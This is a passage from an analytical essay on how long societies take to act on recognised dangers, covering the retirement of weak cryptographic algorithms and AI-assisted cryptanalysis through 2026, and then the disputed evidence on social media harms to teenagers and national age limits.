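Hash functions allow a finer measurement, because cryptographers often find a weakness on paper years before anyone can exploit it. They judge an attack by comparing it with a brute-force search. If a fingerprint has *n* bits, a brute-force search is likely to find a collision after about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, for the same reason that a group of 23 people will probably include two who share a birthday. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, has 128-bit fingerprints, so a collision should take about 2⁶⁴ attempts. SHA-1, an NSA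 design from 1995, has 160-bit fingerprints, so a collision should take about 2⁸⁰.

Cryptographers found a minor flaw in MD5 in 1993. The German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a more serious one in 1996, and specialists began advising against MD5 for new uses. In August 2004 the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues produced MD5 collisions in about an hour on a large computer. Six months later Wang and two others showed that finding a SHA-1 collision would take about 2⁶⁹ attempts instead of 2⁸⁰. That was about 2,000 times less computation, but still too much for anyone to try. Researchers at Google and a Dutch institute published the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017.

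| | First published weakness | First practical break | Official end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1975 | June 1997 | May 2005 |
| MD5 | 1993, more seriously 1996 | August 2004 | March 2011, for signatures |
| SHA-1 | February 2005 | February 2017 | End of 2013 for new government signatures; end of 2030 for all uses |

The SHA-1 dates look much better than the others. In 2006 NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures after 2010. It later gave them three more years, but because officials had acted on the trend, the rule still took effect more than three years before anyone produced a collision. Retiring SHA-1 completely is taking much longer. The deadline is the end of 2030, almost 26 years after Wang's result of February 2005.

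An algorithm can stay in use long after it is officially retired. In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spyware on computers in the Middle East that had used an MD5 collision to pass as a genuine Microsoft update. Microsoft had advised customers against MD5 in 2008, but one of its own licensing services still signed certificates with it. In 2024, twenty years after Wang's collisions, another group of researchers broke into a common network login system by exploiting its use of MD5.

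### Why the old algorithms stay

A lack of substitutes explains little of the delay. The successor to SHA-1 was already a standard in 2002, three years before the attack that made people want it. Refrigerator makers, by contrast, had no ready substitute for CFCs in 1987.

The main obstacle is that two computers can only communicate if both support the same algorithm. A bank that switches off the old one cuts off every customer, cash machine and supplier that has not yet switched. So the bank supports both, and an attacker who can force a connection to use the weaker one can still exploit its weakness. Some equipment, such as smart cards and industrial controllers, has the algorithm built into chips that nobody can update. Archives of signed documents still need software that can check old signatures. A weak algorithm also works as well as a strong one until someone attacks it, so whoever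 pays for the replacement sees no benefit.

Replacement goes faster when a few organizations control the connection. In 2014 Google announced that Chrome would start warning users about sites with SHA-1 certificates, and by early 2017 the main browsers were rejecting them. Website owners who had ignored NIST for years did not want to lose visitors. Browser makers had roughly as much influence over websites as NIH had over American biologists, because both could withhold something everyone needed.

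### Retiring RSA keys before anyone breaks them

Officials have had to rely on forecasts to choose a retirement date for RSA. RSA uses the product of two primes, which is harder to factor the longer it is. Each factoring record gives some idea of how many years a product of a given size will remain secure.

| Size of number factored | Date |
|---|---|
| 512 bits | August 1999 |
| 768 bits | December 2009 |
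| 829 bits | February 2020 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 |

According to *Integer factorization records*, the 1999 result used a large group of contributors and a Cray supercomputer. The 829-bit record stood for six and a half years until Eric Lu broke it, which Gudipati (2026) noted the next day in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as hard to break as a 74-bit key for ordinary encryption. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, beat Lu's record by using the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), which are also used to train AI models. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

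Even after two records in 16 days, progress was slightly behind its earlier pace. Between 1999 and 2020 the record rose by about 15 bits a year, which would have brought it to roughly 930 bits by September 2026, rather than 896. But one person with an AI coding agent and some idle hardware now did what had once taken an international team.

The usual formula for the difficulty of factoring suggests that a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. That would be around 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs, ignoring a late stage of the calculation that is hard to divide among machines. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and found a way to factor such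 keys with less computation.

By then 1024-bit keys had been officially obsolete for almost thirteen years. Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer had estimated in 2003 that a specialized machine costing about $10 million could factor one in a year. NIST set a retirement date of 2010, extended it, and disallowed the keys for new government signatures after the end of 2013. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates chose the same deadline. This retirement went better than most in cryptography because the rule came before the attack. Capability triggers for AI systems are meant to work the same way, with the decision made in advance. People who still have 1024-bit keys in old equipment are exposed, despite years of warning.

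Most RSA keys now have 2048 bits. Both Kovacs and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describe keys of that size as out of reach for such methods. By the same formula, a 2048-bit number is tens of billions of times harder to factor than the September record. More GPUs will not close that gap, but a different kind of machine or new mathematics might.

### Quantum computers and Mosca's inequality

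In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and Shor's algorithm uses them to find a repeating pattern that reveals the factors. The algorithm also breaks Diffie and Hellman's key exchange and its later version, elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys than RSA. Ordinary encryption with long keys is much less affected. No machine in 1994 could run the algorithm at a useful scale, and none has publicly done so since.

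The danger is unusual because experts agree about the mechanism and disagree only about the date. Estimates of the machine required have fallen steeply, and the reductions came from better ways of using a quantum computer rather than from better hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million imperfect qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced this to under a million qubits and less than a week. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum proposed a design that would need fewer than 100,000, provided engineers can connect distant qubits in ways that are difficult on some kinds of hardware. A month later Google researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, and that it would take only minutes.

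Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the question of timing into an inequality. Let *X* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *Y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *Z* the years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break it. There is a problem if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

For example, a hospital in 2026 might need to keep its records confidential for 10 years and take 8 years to change its systems. If the quantum computer arrives in 12 years, in 2038, the hospital will have finished four years earlier, in 2034. But anyone who had copied its encrypted traffic could then read what it sent between 2028 and 2034, which would still need to be confidential. The exposed period is six years, the amount by which 10 + 8 exceeds 12. To avoid it, the hospital would have to finish by 2028.

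The inequality shows why a danger can be urgent before a working example exists. It also shows why protecting secrets is more urgent than protecting signatures. A signature forged in 2038 can't be used to log in to a system in 2030, so *X* is close to zero for most signatures. Long-lived equipment such as satellites and cars is an exception, since it may still trust an old signing key decades later. The formula's weak point is that nobody knows *Z*, so optimists and pessimists about quantum computing can use it to reach opposite conclusions.

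In 2016 NIST opened its competition for *post-quantum* algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. It published the first three standards in August 2024, which ABI Research's *U.S. NIST Publishes Draft Guidance* lists as ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. That was 30 years after Shor's result, but researchers spent much of the last eight of those years attacking the candidates, and they succeeded often enough to justify the wait. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on an ordinary processor, so a government that had ordered everyone to adopt SIKE in 2021 would have made things worse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in another candidate, HAWK, that roughly halved its effective key strength. HAWK had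 survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), and its designers withdrew it.

The American timetable developed as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | A presidential memorandum sets 2035 as the target for federal systems |
| November 2024 | NIST's draft plan proposes retiring RSA and elliptic curves |
| June 2026 | An executive order sets deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures in the most important systems, and 2035 for the rest |
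| October 2026 | NIST's final plan |

The 2022 target comes from *NIST's Urgent Call* (Mabey, 2024), and the deadlines of the June order come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *deprecated* algorithms, which NIST discourages but still permits, from *disallowed* ones, which nobody may use in systems that follow NIST's standards (Encryption Consulting). NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*). The 2035 date is 41 years after Shor's paper and 11 years after the first replacement standards.

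Replacement has been uneven, as one would expect from the history of SHA-1. The internet company Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange, largely because a few browser makers and network companies had switched it on. The move to post-quantum signatures, which involves many more organizations, had barely started.

### The weaknesses of December 2026

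Mosca's *Z* stands for the arrival of a quantum computer, but a mathematical discovery would do the same damage. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Those operators already faced a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

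Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not have them. They named no algorithm and withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the news took to reach the government or the public.

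*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses, several of which point to 256-bit elliptic curves. One cryptographer inferred this from which algorithms the NSA told people to remove, and another heard it from a source he trusts, but this is weak evidence. To a cryptographer, "broken" may also mean only that an attack takes less computation than it should, as with SHA-1 in 2005. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised moving quickly.

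Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a separate result about the *lattice* mathematics behind two of the new standards. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the lattice attack needs a quantum computer and vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already impractical. The attack matters because security would grow more slowly than people had thought if designers scaled up the lattices in a certain way. The panel advised continuing the transition, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can swap algorithms quickly. Faster swaps would shorten the replacement lag, *Y*, for every future weakness, including unforeseen ones.

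On 3 December, 37 days after finalizing its plan, NIST (2026) responded by urging organizations to accelerate "aggressively". According to Soghoian, it also promised to issue a faster retirement timetable soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they succeed, they will show that much of the usual delay is a matter of priorities, at least for rich companies with modern software. Soghoian worries about other organizations, because a rushed replacement can take down important systems, and organizations that do not know which algorithm is weak cannot tell what to replace first.

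The older dispute about control has also come back. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see any significant findings first. These rules, if imposed, would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

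The record from 1977 to 2000 mostly supports him, but Diffie and Hellman needed only paper, whereas these discoveries came from models that a handful of companies have. Those companies can agree to stop, and the agreement could hold for as long as nobody else has a comparable model. One of the sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

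## Recognition while the evidence is disputed: social media and young people

In cryptography, specialists agreed that the old algorithms were weak, but organizations still took years to replace them. Social media presents nearly the reverse problem, *contested recognition*, in which governments act on a danger while specialists still disagree about whether it does harm, or how much. Governments also acted on ozone in 1987 before the evidence was settled, but research flights could resolve that dispute within weeks. Researchers have argued about social media and teenagers for more than a decade, despite a great deal of new data.

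Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, divide the harms blamed on social media into direct and indirect ones. The direct harms include bullying by classmates and sextortion, in which criminals blackmail teenagers over sexual images. The indirect harms include depression and anxiety. Hardly anyone disputes that the direct harms happen, though estimates of how often vary. Most of the research and disagreement is about the indirect harms, which are much harder to establish because depression has many causes and most depressed teenagers would be using social media anyway.

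### From a college website to a legal age limit

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. The age of 13 comes from a 1998 American law on collecting children's data, not from research on child development. Instagram launched in 2010. Today up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use social media, and more than a third say they use it "almost constantly", according to *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026).

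In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report for doctors that described "Facebook depression" in teenagers, an early warning based on very little research. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt credits the psychologist Jean Twenge with the first major alarm, in a 2017 Atlantic article. Twenge had noticed that American teenagers' mental health began to worsen around 2012, about when smartphones became common. In the government's survey of high schools, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell slightly to 53% in 2023.

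In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied from Facebook, which owned Instagram. Facebook's researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on eleven other problems, including loneliness and sadness, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram helped than hurt. Both points were fair. The research recorded what girls believed had caused their feelings, and people are often wrong about that, so the slides are better evidence of what the company knew than of Instagram's effects.

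In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory saying there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. This puts the burden of proof on those who say it is safe. He did not say that social media causes depression. That December, a committee of the National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Both statements can be true. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski point out in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026) that scientific bodies have reached different conclusions on this subject and given different advice.

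In Britain, much of the pressure for a law followed the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm online. A coroner found in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and since July 2025 platforms have had to keep such material away from children. The Act deals with particular kinds of content, so the case for it depends little on how social media affects the average teenager.

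Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered that it covered ten large services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. A company that fails to comply can be fined A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

| | Event | Date |
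|---|---|---|
| First warning | American paediatricians' report | 2011 |
| Decisive evidence | None that both sides accept | |
| Expert recognition | None | |
| Official recognition in the US | Surgeon General's advisory | May 2023 |
| Binding action | Online Safety Act in Britain | October 2023 |
| | Minimum age in Australia | December 2025 |

Australia's age limit came 14 years after the first warning in 2011, or eight years after Twenge's 2017 article. Both figures matter less than the two empty cells in the table.

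### Correlations in large surveys

The simplest way to look for harm is to ask many teenagers how much they use social media and how they feel. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Such an analysis involves many choices, such as which questions measure well-being and which facts about a family to adjust for, so they ran thousands of defensible versions and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about the same as eating potatoes, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

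The comparison with potatoes made the result famous, but a share of variation is hard to interpret. It is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% means a correlation of about 0.06. Suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users, and call the less happy half of all teenagers unhappy. With a correlation of 0.06, about 53% of heavy users would be unhappy, compared with 47% of light users. Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022, looking at social media instead of all screens and at girls separately from boys. In some of the data they found correlations of about 0.2. At that level, about 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users would be unhappy, a difference that would matter to most parents.

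Neither correlation shows the direction of causation. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that young people who already have problems go on to use social media more, not the other way round. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, from Haidt's side of the argument, disputes this. Studies that follow the same teenagers over time should help, but their results conflict. Orben and colleagues found in 2022 that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. University of Manchester researchers who followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression.

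Teenagers who don't use social media at all are a poor comparison group. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* reports a study in which non-users in the last three years of school had higher odds of low well-being than moderate users, three times as high for boys and 1.79 times as high for girls. Techdirt takes this as strong evidence against bans. But a 17-year-old boy with no social media in the 2020s is unusual, and he may be off it because he has few friends. The comparison is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if his whole class left.

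### When Facebook reached American colleges

Between 2004 and 2006, Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another. In a 2022 paper, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this as a natural experiment. They matched the dates on which colleges got Facebook with a long-running survey of students' health, and compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet. Anything that affected students everywhere, such as the economy, would show up in both groups and cancel out.

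Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. The economists estimated that this was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Reports of severe depression rose by about 7%, and reports of anxiety disorders rose by about 20%.

This is probably the best evidence that a social network can harm mental health, because it measures what happens when a whole community joins. The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective than the others, but the economists found that students' mental health had followed similar trends beforehand. The harder problem is that the users were college students, mostly at computers, on a website that had no news feed until September 2006, so nobody can say with much confidence whether a 13-year-old on TikTok would fare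 better or worse.

### Paying people to quit

Randomized experiments can test whether social media use makes people feel worse or whether people who feel worse use it more. Before the 2018 American elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists offered Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivating made them feel better by about 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with more than 35,000 people, found gains of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

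So quitting seems to help adults a little, on average, for a few weeks. The participants knew they had quit, though, and may have expected to feel better. A more basic limitation is that none of the 40 randomized experiments on cutting back social media included anyone under 16, the age group the new laws are for, according to an audit by Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers (described by ScienceBlog).

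Haidt's side has a good answer to the small effects found in experiments. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these experiments test the wrong thing. They measure the effects of quitting social media rather than joining it, and they last weeks, while a teenager may use social media for years. They also have one person quit while her friends carry on, but Haidt and Twenge attribute the harm to nearly all teenagers adopting social media at once.

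To see how much the last difference could matter, suppose that mass adoption lowers a girl's well-being by ten points on some scale. Two points come from her own phone use, and eight from her friends no longer meeting after school. A trial that pays her to quit can recover only the two points, and it may also lower her well-being by cutting her off from the group chat. Vaccine trials have a similar problem, because one person's risk of infection depends on how many others are vaccinated.

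There is some evidence that people feel trapped in this way. In another experiment, American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave together.

Felton argues that small effects in these trials do little to refute the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but does not endorse the claim. The argument also weakens Haidt and Rausch's case, which includes the quitting experiments among its seven lines of evidence. If the trials cannot test the effects of mass adoption, a positive result doesn't confirm those effects either.

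### Australia's first results

So far, Australia's law has mostly tested whether platforms check ages, although it looks like the missing experiment because it covers a whole country and the right ages. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys from just before the law took effect with a smaller one three months later. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used one, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

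Most children who still had accounts had not needed to get around an age check. Their most common explanation, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked their age. Children reported little or no change in their well-being. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, a result that was probably unwelcome to the law's supporters.

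Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be similar except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in daily use at the sixteenth birthday would be an effect of the law. They estimated a difference of about five percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which rules out almost nothing. Of the 408 teenagers who completed the study, only 87 were close enough to the cut-off to be included in that calculation, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect a jump of 45 points. This kind of comparison would also miss effects on whole friendship groups, because 15- and 16-year-olds often share a classroom.

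The simple before-and-after figures are a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

Later evidence suggests that the effect may fade. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months, and about 5% two months later. The teenagers said they would obey if two out of three of their peers did, and they thought that those who obeyed were less popular. If a quarter obey and most people are waiting for two-thirds, the quarter will tend to drift back. (The figure of 5% does not contradict the regulator's survey, which included children as young as ten, many of whom never had accounts.)

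The surveys show that an age limit does not keep teenagers off social media if platforms barely enforce it. None of this shows whether social media harms teenagers, because the well-being of those who keep using it should not change much whether the harm is large or zero.

### The argument between Haidt and Odgers

Haidt and Twenge use several kinds of evidence to argue that social media harms teenagers' mental health. Teenagers' mental health got worse soon after social media spread, more so for girls, who use visual platforms more. Heavy users are more often depressed. Students' mental health got worse when Facebook reached their colleges, and people who quit social media feel slightly better. Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction.

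Odgers, reviewing Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* in Nature, wrote that its central claim about an epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science". She and others point to different causes, including economic hardship after the 2008 financial crisis. The timing is also disputed. Felton notes that suicides among American teenagers began to rise around 2008, before most teenagers had smartphones. If social media were the cause, well-being should also have declined wherever it spread. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre looked at Facebook's adoption in 72 countries between 2008 and 2019 and found no evidence that well-being fell as more people joined. Their figures were national averages for people aged 15 and over, so the study could easily have missed an effect on 13-year-old girls.

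Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* sets out Odgers's case that the bans are the wrong response. That is separate from the claim that social media did not cause the decline. Someone could accept that social media was not the cause and still support an age limit to prevent sextortion.

Haidt and Rausch have recently shifted some of the argument from the cause of the decline to what they call the product safety question, whether social media is reasonably safe for children. A toy that injures one child in a thousand is unsafe even if it has no visible effect on national health statistics. This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on average effects, and it is much easier to defend than the claim about an epidemic. But it leaves open the right remedy, because cars and swimming pools also injure children, and governments regulate them without banning them for everyone under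 16.

The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof as well as about the statistics, so more data would narrow their disagreement but not end it. Haidt's side sees social media as a consumer product that companies should show to be safe, while critics see it as a place where young people talk to each other, and think a government needs good evidence before closing it.

On the evidence so far, social media probably does some harm to the average young user and a good deal to others. It has not yet been shown to be the main cause of the decline since 2012.

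### Why the moment was hard to see

Asbestosis left scars that doctors could recognize, but depression was common before social media and looks the same whatever causes it. Social media could therefore cause many more cases without any one person noticing the increase. Suppose it raised the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 12%. A school counsellor with 50 pupils would see six cases instead of five and would not notice the difference, but a country with ten million teenagers would have 200,000 more cases.

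Comparison groups also disappeared quickly. Braghieri and colleagues could compare colleges with and without Facebook only because the company took two years to reach them all. By the time Twenge raised the alarm in 2017, nearly every American teenager had access to social media, and the few without it were unlike the rest. This is a harsh form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which researchers lose the means of learning what a technology does as it spreads.

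Social media companies could have found out much more than anyone else about how their products affect users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote, and found a very slight effect. Outside researchers mostly have to ask teenagers how long they spend online, and people's estimates match their phones' records rather poorly.

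In 2020 Facebook, now called Meta, ran its own deactivation test. According to court filings made public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company then ended the project. Meta said the method was flawed. The reported result was similar to what Allcott's group had already published, so it would not have settled the argument, though a series of such tests on teenagers might have.

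The disclosures of 2021 may also have made the problem worse. A company that studies harm creates documents that can be used against it, so its lawyers have reason to discourage such research. Under European rules that took effect in October 2025, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms, which should help if the companies cooperate.

### Courts and age limits in late 2026

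American courts have become a second route to official recognition. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their platforms as a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The judge let the $6 million Los Angeles verdict stand (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

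A second trial never took place. The plaintiff, a teenager from Florida, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped the case against Meta days before it was due to start (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Thousands more jury trials are to come, according to *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs' lawyers have focused on design, such as endless feeds. Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims over AI chatbots.

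A jury in such a case decides whether a product probably contributed to one person's injuries. It doesn't have to decide how the product affects the average teenager, and jurors are not well placed to judge that. The verdicts still give companies a financial reason to change their products before the science is settled.

Governments have been faster to announce restrictions than to implement them. In *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, Perrino (2026) counted more than 60 countries that were formally exploring restrictions in October 2026, but only seven that had implemented bans.

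| Place | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Australia | Under-16 limit in force since December 2025 |
| Britain | Government announced a plan for an under-16 ban in June 2026 |
| European Union | Proposal for a ban under 13 and limited, supervised access until 15 |
| Malaysia | Ban with checks of government identity documents, postponed from June 2026 to January 2027 |
| California | Law against addictive features for under-16s, due to take effect in early 2027 |
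| Estonia, Mexico, South Africa | Have ruled out or oppose a full ban |

*The UK is banning children's social media use* (ABC News, 2026) describes the British plan, and *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) describes the Californian law. Malaysia postponed its ban after companies declined to comply. Perrino finds that governments generally prefer rules about safe design to complete bans. Such rules may be the better choice while the evidence is so uncertain, because a teenager loses little from a limit on endless feeds or night-time notifications if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

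Australia is trying to make its law work. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Hearings on legal challenges to the rule were due in November (EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*).

### Too late or too early

If Haidt and Twenge are right, societies recognized the harm too late for a whole generation. A girl who was 13 when paediatricians published their warning in 2011 was about 27 when the first broad national age limit took effect. Companies had some of the relevant evidence by 2019, and governments had reason to demand it. On this view, Australia acted about a decade late, and the countries still drafting laws are even later.

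If Odgers, Przybylski and Orben are right, the bans may be an overreaction. They take something useful from many teenagers, including isolated ones who find friends online, and they require platforms to check the ages of adults too. They may also use money and attention that could have gone to mental health care. Most teenagers have ignored Australia's ban, which limits its drawbacks and benefits equally.

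The answer can differ between harms. Whichever side is right about depression, governments were slow to deal with sextortion and material that encourages suicide, which were clearly dangerous even without a population study. For depression and anxiety, a temporary age limit with a serious evaluation could be a reasonable bet, like the one biologists made in 1974. Australia has arranged surveys at 12 and 24 months and an independent review of the law. In a statement carried by Medianet (2026), the regulator's chief, Julie Inman Grant, said that some benefits may take years to appear. That is plausible, but it also means that a disappointing result in 2027 will not persuade supporters that they were wrong.

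Better evidence could come from a trial that Orben is helping to lead in Bradford, in the north of England, which limits social media for whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 instead of for scattered individuals. Age limits that start at different times in different countries could also let researchers compare young people with and without access, as they could while Facebook was still opening to colleges, as long as enough teenagers actually leave the platforms.

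## How often public warnings were right

People who want governments to act on a new danger often appeal to history. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Somebody warned of most real dangers before they did much harm.
2. People at the time could have told those warnings from false ones.
3. Acting on the warnings would have cost less than waiting did.
4. Governments should therefore act on new warnings.

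The former American officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy make a version of this argument in their 2017 book *Warnings*. According to a review (NDU Press, 2017), they object to half-measures, including the common one of studying a threat further. Whether they are right depends on the first three steps, which several collections of old warnings partly test.

### Dangers that somebody had warned about

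The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection of histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in two volumes. The first, in 2001, contained 14, including those of asbestos and CFCs. The second, in 2013, brought the total to 34.

For the first volume, the editors chose well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. In every case, people had thought the substance or activity harmless and later found that it wasn't. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, each author first had to answer when the first credible scientific warning appeared. An author asked this will usually find a warning, so the volume was unlikely to contradict the first step of the argument.

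Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman wrote about ozone, and Morris Greenberg, who had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, was one of the two authors on asbestos. They knew their subjects very well, but a scientist who gave or supported a warning may remember it as clearer than it seemed to others.

It is probably true, in a weak sense, that every danger had a warning, because a historian who searches enough can usually find somebody who said something, as Lucy Deane did about asbestos in 1898. The European Environment Agency does accept that nobody could have foreseen some of the harms. But even if every danger had a warning, that would not show how often warnings were right. Finding that out requires including the warnings that came to nothing, and the agency's 2001 volume, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, has none.

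Its editors invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution and discussed several with them, but thought none suitable. Some people recommended a list of about 25 from the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it considers baseless scares. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, but the people who had recommended the list did not take up the offer. Other suggestions included the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers had spent years fixing the problem, so the quiet New Year could mean that they had succeeded or that the danger had been small.

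### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made a much more thorough search. To test the common complaint that precaution leads to many unnecessary rules, they drew on published work and interviews to gather 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. More than a quarter of these cases appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997).

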